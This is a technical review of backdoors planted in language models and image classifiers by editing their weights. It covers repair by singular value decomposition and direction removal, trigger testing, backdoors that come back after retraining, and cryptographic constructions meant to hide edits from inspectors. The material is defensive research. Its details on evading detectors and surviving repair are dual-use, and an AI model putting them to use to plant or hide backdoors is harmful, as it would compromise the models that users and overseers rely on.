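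Quantising the model, which means storing its weights at lower precision, seems to be untested as a repair for these edits, but there are reasons to doubt it would work. SoleFlip works on 8-bit models, so 8-bit storage doesn't in itself prevent a backdoor. Rounding also moves the weights far too little to undo a large change to one neuron.

A rank-one edit can survive rounding even when each change is much smaller than a rounding step, because the changes all follow one pattern and their effects add up, while rounding errors mostly cancel out. The smallest edit in *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* changed a 2,048 by 8,192 matrix by 0.29% of its norm. If the largest weight is five times the typical one, the edit's effect on an input that fully matches its pattern would be about 23 times the error from 8-bit rounding. With 4-bit rounding, the two would be about equal, but errors that large could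 also damage the model's ordinary abilities.

### Removing a rank-one edit without the original weights

Rank-one edits have a structure that a defender can try to remove directly. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, do this by applying singular value decomposition to the edited matrix itself, instead of to its difference from a trusted copy. The result is a sum of rank-one pieces, largest first:

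*M* = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Each piece responds to one direction in the input, *v*, and produces one direction in the output, *u*. The singular value, σ, is the strength of the response.

Suppose the original matrix has rows (2, 0) and (0, 2), and an attacker adds 3 to every entry. The edited matrix has rows (5, 3) and (3, 5), and splits into two pieces:

| Piece | First row | Second row | Singular value |
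|---|---|---|---|
| Leading | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | 8 |
| Second | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | 2 |

The repair drops the leading piece and keeps the second. Here is what each version of the matrix does to two inputs:

| Input | Original output | Edited output | Output after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (8, 8) | (0, 0) |
| (1, −1) | (2, −2) | (2, −2) | (2, −2) |

The edit affects only the first input. The repair removes that effect, but also the original response to that input, because the leading piece contained both. That response was half of what this tiny matrix did. A real matrix has thousands of pieces, so removing a few may do little harm.

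The method depends on the edit being strong enough to dominate the leading pieces. In GPT2-XL, an older language model, the leading piece of the edited matrix pointed in almost the same direction as the edit, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. In Llama 3, the similarity was only 0.20, and the edit was spread over several pieces.

Youssef and colleagues used ROME to make 310 single-fact edits in each of four models. They then dropped between 1 and 15 leading pieces and checked whether the model's next token matched the original answer or the edited one.

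| Model | Original answer back after dropping 1 piece | Best result (pieces dropped) | Edited answer remaining at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 87% | 94.5% (11) | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 32% | 80.0% (14) | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5% | 80.0% (15) | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32% | 62.9% (13) | 26.1% |

They chose the best number of pieces to drop using the same edits they report results on, which a real defender couldn't do. This matters little, because dropping 15 pieces in every model would have lowered the results by at most 1.3 points. The method removes the false answer more often than it restores the true one, which suits someone who mainly wants to disable a payload.

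The repair seems to do little damage, since repaired Llama 3 models did about as well as the edited ones on six language tasks. The comparison doesn't include the original model, so we can't tell from it whether the edits themselves had done harm. On the edited facts, the repair also brought GPT-J's next-token probabilities closer to the original model's, cutting the KL divergence from 11.6 to 0.2.

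The same procedure may also reveal tampering. Youssef and colleagues had models continue each of 100 ordinary passages by five tokens, repeating this with 0 to 15 pieces dropped, and counted the different continuations. GPT-J produced an average of 2.46 per passage with an edited matrix and 1.37 with the original. For Llama 3, the figures were 1.84 and 1.36. The test doesn't require knowing the trigger or the edited fact, but these averages don't show how many clean models a given threshold would flag.

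A second method, EditScope, recovers the false answer from the edited matrix. It identified this answer correctly for 88% to nearly 100% of ROME-type edits, depending on the model. But it was trained on 600 example edits to the same model, and making those would normally require an unedited copy. A defender who had that copy could compare it directly with the suspect model.

Edits made with other methods are harder to reverse. AlphaEdit restricts its changes so that they disturb other knowledge less, and those changes barely show in the leading pieces. Reversing its edits in Llama 3 worked 64% of the time at best, and only after dropping 2,162 pieces from each edited matrix, more than half of the total.

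All these tests used edited facts. Youssef and colleagues didn't try the method on triggered backdoors or on edits to a few neurons. It seems most likely to work on ROME-style backdoors, which use the same kind of edit.

Many of the edits in *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* are probably too weak to stand out among the leading singular components of the edited matrix. If the rest of that 2,048 by 8,192 matrix were random, a rank-one edit would begin to stand out only when its norm reached about 1.6% of the matrix's norm, and 10 of the 17 rank-one edits fall well below that. The single-neuron edit is stronger, but a defender who has located the neuron can just set its outgoing weights to zero.

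*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports the closest test on triggered backdoors. Its method, OrthoPurify, briefly retrains a copy of the model on 64 clean examples to stand in for a clean model, then removes suspicious directions from the weights of an adapter module. This cut attack success to 0% in every setting. However, the backdoors were made by retraining, so they may have left much clearer traces in the weights than a careful sparse edit would.

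### Removing the direction a known trigger uses

A defender who knows the trigger doesn't have to guess which direction to remove. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, average a model's activations on triggered and ordinary prompts and use the difference to find a backdoor direction, *b*. In the simplest version, with *b* scaled to length 1, the repair changes each matrix that adds to the model's running result:

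new *W* = *W* − *b*(*b*ᵀ*W*)

The new matrix can't add anything along *b*. In the small example above, choosing the direction (1, 1) gives the same repaired matrix as dropping the leading piece.

This simple version can seriously weaken the model's refusals, because the backdoor direction overlaps with directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests. In one test, it increased harmful responses by 14 percentage points. The full method, NEEDLE, which protects four refusal directions, limited the increase to about 6 points.

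Across six backdoors, NEEDLE cut average attack success from 99.5% to 1.7% in a Gemma model and from 99.1% to 5.0% in a Qwen model. Retraining on examples that paired the trigger with normal answers reduced the average to about 29% in both models. Nearly all the remaining successful attacks came from two backdoors that insert a secret key into code. The retraining examples were general instructions, so the models may not have learned to ignore the trigger in coding tasks.

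All six backdoors came from poisoned data, so NEEDLE's success on them doesn't show that it would work on Lazarus. Each neuron edited in Lazarus promotes a different token, so removing one averaged direction might leave most of the payload intact.

### Testing with the trigger

The most direct test of a repair is to run the true trigger through the repaired model, in the kind of input where it used to work. If the payload never appears in 100 trials, the trigger's real success rate could still be 3%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials with no payload.

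For a payload of several tokens, the defender should also measure each token's probability separately. Suppose a repair lowers the model's probability for each of seven payload tokens to 70%. With random sampling, the model would produce the whole payload only about 8% of the time, so the repair would look fairly successful. But a system that always chooses the most likely token would still produce the whole payload every time.

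The defender should then vary the trigger's position, the surrounding text and the trigger itself. This is especially important after a repair based on a reconstructed trigger, which may differ from the real one. If the trigger is unknown, the defender can't measure the attack success rate. They can still test the repair method on other edited models of the same design whose triggers are known, but that can't confirm that this model is clean.

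### Backdoors that survive a low success rate

A repair can stop the trigger from working without removing the backdoor. In the toy network, lowering the neuron's outgoing weight from 2 to 0.7 reduces its contribution on triggered images from 10 to 3.5. The correct class now scores highest, by 0.5, so the attack's measured success rate is zero. But the neuron still activates on the trigger, and the backdoor would work again if the weight rose above 0.8.

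Two 2024 studies of image models found this problem in practice. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024) compared activations inside backdoored, repaired and clean models. In the repaired models, the neurons involved in the backdoor still responded to triggered images much as they had before the repair, even when the attack success rate was close to zero.

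Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, found that repaired models quickly relearned their backdoors, while clean models didn't learn them under the same conditions. Models repaired with the true trigger and correct labels also resisted relearning, but reconstructed triggers gave less lasting protection. Min and colleagues attribute the relearning to most repairs stopping as soon as the backdoor's success rate is low, while the weights are still too close to the backdoored version. Their repair method, PAM, moves the weights further from that version, and models repaired with it resisted relearning much better.

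Later work supports this. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found that its own method prevented backdoors from returning, PAM did so for some attacks, and the other repairs it tested did not. In *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) suggest that repairs are also incomplete because existing methods are imprecise at identifying the neurons a backdoor uses.

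These studies used backdoors introduced during training. A sparse edit should be easier to remove completely, because restoring or zeroing every altered neuron leaves none of the edit behind. Retraining, clipping or pruning only some of the altered neurons could leave the same kind of remnant.

Testers should therefore try the trigger again after giving a repaired model further harmless training, since many users will retrain it anyway. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) describes a suitable procedure and applies it to both BadEdit's direct edits and poisoned models. The procedure retrains the model first on clean examples of the original task, then on programming and maths. Measuring attack success after each stage would show whether the backdoor fades or comes back.

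### What the repair costs

A repair can seriously damage one class even when average accuracy rises. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair of a 100-class image classifier that cut attack success to 0.05% and raised overall accuracy by 0.72 points, but the worst-affected class lost 24 to 26 points in each of three runs. In a test set with classes of equal size, a loss of 25 points in one of 100 classes lowers the average by only 0.25 points, which small gains in other classes can offset.

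The defender therefore has to compare every class before and after the repair, not only the backdoor's target. In 36 of the 48 combinations of dataset, attack and repair that Song and colleagues report, the target class was never the one that lost the most.

For a language model, the equivalent is to test different abilities separately, including whether it still refuses harmful requests. These tests also help explain why attack success falls after a repair. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tested repairs on EmbedX, a backdoor in the embedding layer, where Tanveer's Phi-2 edit also makes some of its changes. The repairs didn't reliably remove EmbedX. One pruning method lowered attack success in Qwen models, but perhaps only because it made the models worse at producing any output.

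## Whether an edit can be hidden from every practical inspection

Every check described so far relies on finding a particular trace, such as an unusual neuron or a small trigger, and an attacker who knows the check can try to avoid leaving that trace. Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors can escape every check a defender could run in practice, including checks nobody has invented yet. However, the proofs cover a narrower set of models and defenders than a reader might expect from the word "undetectable".

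### What "undetectable" means

In the definition, a referee tosses a coin to decide whether to give a tester a clean model or a tampered one, and the tester guesses which it is. The tester's advantage is its true positive rate minus its false positive rate, so random guessing scores 0 and a perfect test scores 1. Zeng and colleagues' five-measurement detector has a true positive rate of 91.4% and a false positive rate of 9.7% against Lazarus, an advantage of about 0.82.

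A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one noticeably better than guessing. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, which rules out trying every possible trigger. In Choudhary and colleagues' version of this definition, the tester may know the full attack method, but not the trigger, the target class or the attacker's random choices.

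A backdoor that a black-box tester cannot detect by querying the model can be obvious to a white-box tester, who can read the model's weights. Hiding a backdoor from a white-box tester is therefore much harder, as Collins, Cumberland and colleagues explain in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026).

### The 2022 proofs

Shafi Goldwasser and three co-authors gave the first proofs of this kind in 2022. Their black-box construction works for any type of model and uses a digital signature as the trigger. The tampered model checks whether the input contains a valid signature, which only someone with the attacker's private key can produce. No amount of querying will find the trigger unless the tester can forge signatures, so a customer of a hosted model can never rule out a backdoor by testing alone. But Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) note in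 *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that someone who can read the weights can easily find the part that checks signatures.

The white-box proofs cover two simple kinds of network, each with a single hidden layer of random weights that training never changes. In one kind, each hidden neuron multiplies the input by its weights and adds an offset to get a score, then outputs the cosine of 2π times that score. The attacker draws the weights so that adding the secret trigger to an input shifts every neuron's score by almost exactly a whole number plus a half. This flips the sign of every neuron's output, so 0.8 becomes about −0.8, and the classifier's decision is reversed.

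Collins and colleagues built this backdoor with ordinary scientific Python libraries. They ran statistical tests on both weights and outputs and found no difference between tampered and clean models. Their work shows that the backdoor is practical to build, but a few tests can't confirm that no efficient test would detect it.

The backdoor may not be worth having, though. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that anyone can efficiently find input changes that fool this network at least as well as the backdoor does, without knowing the secret.

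The proofs don't extend easily to trained networks. When a layer's weights are supposed to be random draws from a known distribution, we can compare a model against an exact description of a clean one, but nobody has such a description for the weights that training produces.

Two later constructions work on language models but have other drawbacks. One scrambles the model's program so that nobody can efficiently work out what it does. Bogdanov and colleagues call this far from practical and point out that even models without a backdoor would have to contain scrambled circuits. The other builds cryptographic functions into a transformer so that nobody can efficiently find the trigger, even with access to the weights. According to Eggen and colleagues, it doesn't achieve full white-box undetectability. A defender might therefore recognise that something is wrong with the model without finding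 the trigger.

### How Sparse Backdoor hides its change

Sparse Backdoor, which Choudhary and colleagues published in May 2026, is an attempt to bring white-box undetectability to ordinary trained image classifiers. Its proof rests on a statistical puzzle called sparse PCA. The solver gets *t* lists of *d* random numbers and has to decide which of two distributions they came from:

plain noise: N(0, *I*)

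noise with a hidden spike: N(0, *I* + θ*vv*ᵀ)

In the first case, the numbers are independent and each has a variance of 1. In the second, the lists have extra variance θ along one secret direction, *v*, which involves only *k* of the *d* positions. A solver with unlimited time could try every set of *k* positions, but there are about 2 × 10³⁸ of them for *d* = 512 and *k* = 22. Researchers believe that no efficient method works when θ is small compared with *k*√(log *d* / *t*).

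The attack changes only the fully connected layers at the end of the classifier. In these layers, each neuron or class has its own column of weights, and each altered column becomes

original column + random noise + ξ*s*

Here *s* is the secret direction, which is the same for every column in the layer, and ξ is a random multiple that differs between columns. In the last layer, the target class gets the largest multiple. The trigger is a faint pattern that moves the image's features along *s*, which raises the target class's logit more than those of the other classes.

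The noise hides the edit but does not help the backdoor work. Without it, the changes to the columns would all be exact multiples of *s*. The proof compares the backdoored model with a clean model, which is the original network with the noise but without the ξ*s* term. Choudhary and colleagues count this noised model as clean because they show that, under certain conditions, it gives the same answers as the original on nearly all inputs.

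The proof works by reduction, showing that any efficient test that separates tampered models from noised ones could also solve sparse PCA. Someone with such a test could take a set of sparse PCA samples, scale them to the size of the noise, add one sample to each column of the original weights and run the test on the resulting model. That model would be a tampered one if the samples had a hidden spike and a noised one if they were plain noise, so the test result would distinguish the two kinds of samples. If sparse PCA has no efficient solution, then no such test can exist. For networks with several fully connected layers, the proof treats one layer at a time.

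### Attack success, detectors and retraining

Choudhary and colleagues tried the attack on three networks and three datasets, with ten random seeds for each combination. They also retrained the fully connected layers for 20 passes on a clean set about 1% the size of the training data.

| Dataset | Network | Accuracy before the edit | Accuracy after the edit | Attack success | Attack success after retraining |
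|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small convolutional | 80.2% | 74.1% | 99.5% | Over 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% | 40.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% | Over 99% |
| House numbers | Small convolutional | 91.1% | 85.2% | 75.5% | 71.1% |
| House numbers | ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% | 3.1% |
| House numbers | Vision transformer | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 63.6% |
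| Traffic signs | Small convolutional | 88.7% | 80.8% | 75.0% | 4.9% |
| Traffic signs | ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% | 21.9% |
| Traffic signs | Vision transformer | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% | 56.2% |

The paper's summary gives an accuracy loss of 1.5 to 8.5 points, but the full range is 0.2 to 9.1. Retraining nearly removed the backdoor in two of the nine cases and had almost no effect on it in three. It restored accuracy much more reliably than it removed the backdoor. In the small network for CIFAR-10, one pass brought accuracy back to 79.1%, while the backdoor still worked on over 99% of triggered images.

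The detection tests used three trigger searches: Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN. Adding up the results from all nine combinations gives these totals:

| Detector | Tampered models flagged | Noised models flagged | Mean advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 30 of 90 | 31 of 90 | 0.14 |
| FeatureRE | 29 of 90 | 28 of 90 | 0.01 |
| UNICORN | 28 of 90 | 15 of 90 | 0.21 |

The overall mean advantage is 0.12, and even that slightly overstates the detectors' performance, because the calculation ignores whether a detector flagged more tampered models or more clean ones. Neural Cleanse, for example, scores 0.14 even though it flagged one more clean model than tampered models. UNICORN seems to have some ability to detect tampering, but it missed more than two thirds of the tampered models.

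None of the three inspects the weights directly. DFBScanner would have been an obvious detector to try, because it reads the last layer, which this attack always changes.

### Where the proof stops applying

The proof compares tampered models with noised ones, but a defender with a trusted copy can compare the model with that copy instead. The noise hides what kind of change the attacker made, but it also makes the change larger by altering every weight in the columns it covers. In a ten-class ResNet-18, that is the whole last layer, or 5,120 weights. The model would fail any digest check, and subtracting the trusted copy would show that someone had altered this layer and nothing else.

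If an inspector has no trusted copy of the model, it matters whether a noised model is the right standard for "clean". Eggen and colleagues object that noised weights don't come from any natural training process. Choudhary and colleagues had already argued that a sound detector shouldn't flag a harmless model, however odd its origin. That is a reasonable definition, but a site that hosts models could accept such false alarms. Publishers have little reason to add random noise to a finished classifier's last layer, so a test that flagged every noised model might rarely affect an honest publisher.

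The theorem's guarantee also doesn't extend to the models in the experiments. For ResNet-18, with 512 inputs to the last layer, *k* = 22 and ten columns, θ has to be small compared with about 17, but the paper's appendix gives it as 419 to 1,164 times *k*, which is at least 9,200, or more than 500 times that limit. Choudhary and colleagues point out that the theorem concerns only how fast θ grows as layers get wider, and they find no sign of it growing too fast. This defends the theorem for increasingly wide layers, but θ is still too large for the guarantee to cover a network of this size.

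At that strength, a defender with the original weights could easily tell a tampered ResNet-18 from a noised one. Singular value decomposition of the difference from the original weights would typically put about 95% of the squared change into a single rank-one piece, compared with about 13% for noise alone. To reach the limit, the attacker would have to make the hidden change about 23 times smaller relative to the noise. This would require either a much weaker backdoor or much more noise, which would reduce accuracy.

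Even accuracy alone distinguishes some edited models from models with only noise added. The noise lowers accuracy by at most about 0.2 points, while the full edit lowers ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 8.5 points. If the results for different seeds are roughly normally distributed, flagging every ResNet-18 below 85% accuracy would catch about 94% of the edited networks and flag almost none of those with only noise. Measuring accuracy is an efficient test, so the guarantee can't hold here. However, a defender would have to know what accuracy to expect, and the test would be much less useful for the vision transformer, which lost only 0.2 points.

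Finally, the difficulty of sparse PCA is a conjecture, which follows from another conjecture about planted cliques. In the planted clique problem, each pair of people in a large network are friends or not at random, except that someone may have secretly picked a group and made all its members friends with each other. The task is to tell whether such a group exists. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) notes that, after decades of effort, nobody has an efficient method when the group is much smaller than the square root of the number of people. Several broad classes of algorithm provably fail, but other algorithms haven't been ruled out.

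The 2022 cosine construction instead assumes that certain problems on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Much of the new cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers also relies on lattices. In early December 2026, AIAIAI.FYI's *Math* listed a report that unreleased Claude models had found theoretical flaws in such cryptography. It is unclear whether the reported flaws affect the problem behind this backdoor.

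### Using directions the model has already learned

Eggen and colleagues' attack, also from May 2026, hides its change along a direction that the network already uses. A classifier that can tell deer from horses must have a direction in its features that separates them. The attack strengthens the network's response along a simplified version of that direction, so a faint trigger pushes images of deer across the boundary. The attacker has to control training, because the method adds an extra layer before training and later merges it into the output layer, which leaves the finished model with the usual design.

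Eggen and colleagues say that the 2022 proofs don't carry over, because trained weights don't follow a known distribution and the direction isn't random, so a tester could estimate it. They conjecture that detection is still impractical, because training itself produces many strong directions and a tester couldn't tell which one an attacker had amplified. The conjecture also assumes that the customer can't train clean models for comparison.

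The experiments covered 16 combinations of network, dataset and class pair, including medical images. Each repair by pruning, clipping or adding noise stopped when accuracy had fallen by about 5%.

| Model tested with the trigger | Average attack success | Lowest attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 53% | 0% |
| Tampered model, no repair | 93% | 85% |
| After pruning | 88% | 44% |
| After clipping | 82% | 35% |
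| After adding noise | 83% | 55% |

The other rows should be read against the first, in which the trigger fools a clean model more than half the time. Much of the attack is therefore an ordinary adversarial example, an input altered to cause a mistake in an untampered network. In one vision transformer, the edit raised the success rate for cars labelled as trucks only from 91% to 95%. In another, for two types of blood cell, the edit raised the rate from 0% to 89% and so accounted for nearly all of the attack's success.

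In two of Eggen and colleagues' ResNet-18 results, clipping removed most of the attack success that the edit had added. It cut the success rate from 90% to 54% in one and from 88% to 35% in the other, and the trigger's success rates on the clean models were 49% and 27%. These results seem to contradict the paper's conclusion that no defence neutralised the backdoor without making the model unusable.

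Neural Cleanse didn't identify the target class reliably in any of the 16 combinations. This is less surprising because the trigger works on images of one class, and the standard search is known to be weak against such triggers. SmoothInv, which reconstructs a trigger from a single image, found patterns that worked well for many classes, so it couldn't single out the target. Eggen and colleagues also report high attack success after five passes of retraining, with or without pruning. As with Sparse Backdoor, nobody tried a detector that compares the output layer's weights between classes, although the edit ends up in that layer.

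The attacker also faces a trade-off. In one ResNet-18, a spike of 0.01 gave a success rate of 24%, little more than the trigger achieves alone. A spike of 0.1 raised the rate to 97% with no loss of accuracy, while a spike of 1 raised it to 100% but cut accuracy from 98% to 81%. A spike between those extremes might escape both an accuracy test and a weight test, but Eggen and colleagues give no rule for how small it must be to stay hidden.

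### Hiding from a tester with unlimited computing power

A tester who could try every possibility could detect the backdoors in all the white-box results so far. In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues published a backdoor that would stay hidden even from such a tester. It goes into the first layer of a network, which must be a fixed random matrix, *A*, that compresses *n* input numbers into a smaller set of *m* numbers.

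The attacker picks a secret list of +1s and −1s, *z*, then draws a random matrix *A* for which *Az* is almost zero. Adding *z* to any input *x* then barely changes the layer's output, since *A*(*x* + *z*) = *Ax* + *Az*. The attacker can therefore produce two very different inputs that the network treats as nearly the same. In one example, an altered image of an ankle boot has nearly the same internal representation as the original.

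Exhaustive search would find *z*, but this would not prove that the matrix was edited, because a few of the 2ⁿ possible lists almost cancel out by chance in an honestly drawn matrix too. Finding such a list in a given matrix is believed to be infeasible, but an attacker can easily choose the list first and then a matrix to fit it. The only statistical trace is that this method produces matrices with many such lists slightly too often. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that no test can use this trace to tell edited matrices from honest ones with an advantage of more than about √(*m*/*n*), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For a layer that compresses 10,000 numbers to 100, that is about 0.1.

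This is the strongest guarantee of the group, but it has little bearing on edits to finished models. The attacker has to choose the matrix before the later layers learn to use its output. Those layers must also meet a strict condition: small changes in their input never cause very large changes in output, and large changes in input never cause very small ones. The backdoor makes two inputs look alike, which could help someone get past a filter, but it doesn't let the attacker choose a payload, such as having a language model write a download command.

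### Whether a general defence is impossible

Hong and colleagues argue that no general defence against backdoors can exist. Defence is difficult partly because an attacker can test an edit against every published defence before releasing it. The signature construction proves a version of their claim for defenders who can only query a model. The claim remains unproved when defenders can read the weights of an ordinary trained network, because Sparse Backdoor's guarantee depends on its noised reference and Eggen and colleagues offer only a conjecture.

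DFBScanner and Zeng and colleagues' detector have both found traces left by real edits. Some traces are necessary for the edit to work, such as the large weights that Lazarus needs in its few neurons. An attacker can spread the edit over more neurons or move it to another layer, but either change can weaken the payload, reduce accuracy or leave a trace somewhere else. A defence can therefore make attacks harder even if it misses some edits.

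Khilar points out that all the undetectability proofs assume an attacker who constructs the weights. An attacker limited to poisoning the training data can install only triggers that a network can learn from examples, and Khilar cites a theoretical argument that a defender with the weights can reconstruct any such trigger. That argument doesn't cover direct edits, because an attacker who writes the weights isn't limited to triggers that training can learn.

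A defender may not need to detect a backdoor to get rid of it. Choudhary and colleagues recommend more work on this approach and point to *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, a 2024 paper by Goldwasser and other co-authors. Its techniques rely on the structure of the task instead of the model. Suppose the correct answer is a linear function of the input, so that

*f*(*x*) = *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*)

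for any *r*. A user who wants the answer for *x* can pick a random *r*, ask the model about *x* + *r* and *r*, and subtract. Neither question contains the trigger, even if *x* does. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, the result is wrong at most 2% of the time, and repeating the process with new values of *r* reduces the risk further. The user never looks at the weights, so it doesn't matter how well the attacker has hidden the change.

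But few practical tasks have this structure. No known formula gives the right label for a photograph from the labels of two random images, or the right command for an agent from its replies to two random requests.

A cruder version of the same idea may work for classifiers. Sparse Backdoor changes only the fully connected layers, so a defender with enough clean data could replace those layers and train new ones without knowing whether anyone had tampered with the originals. Choudhary and colleagues instead retrained the existing layers, starting from the backdoored weights and giving the backdoor a chance to survive. Replacing the output layer would also remove Eggen and colleagues' edit, but their trigger would probably still cause misclassifications fairly often, as it does in clean models.
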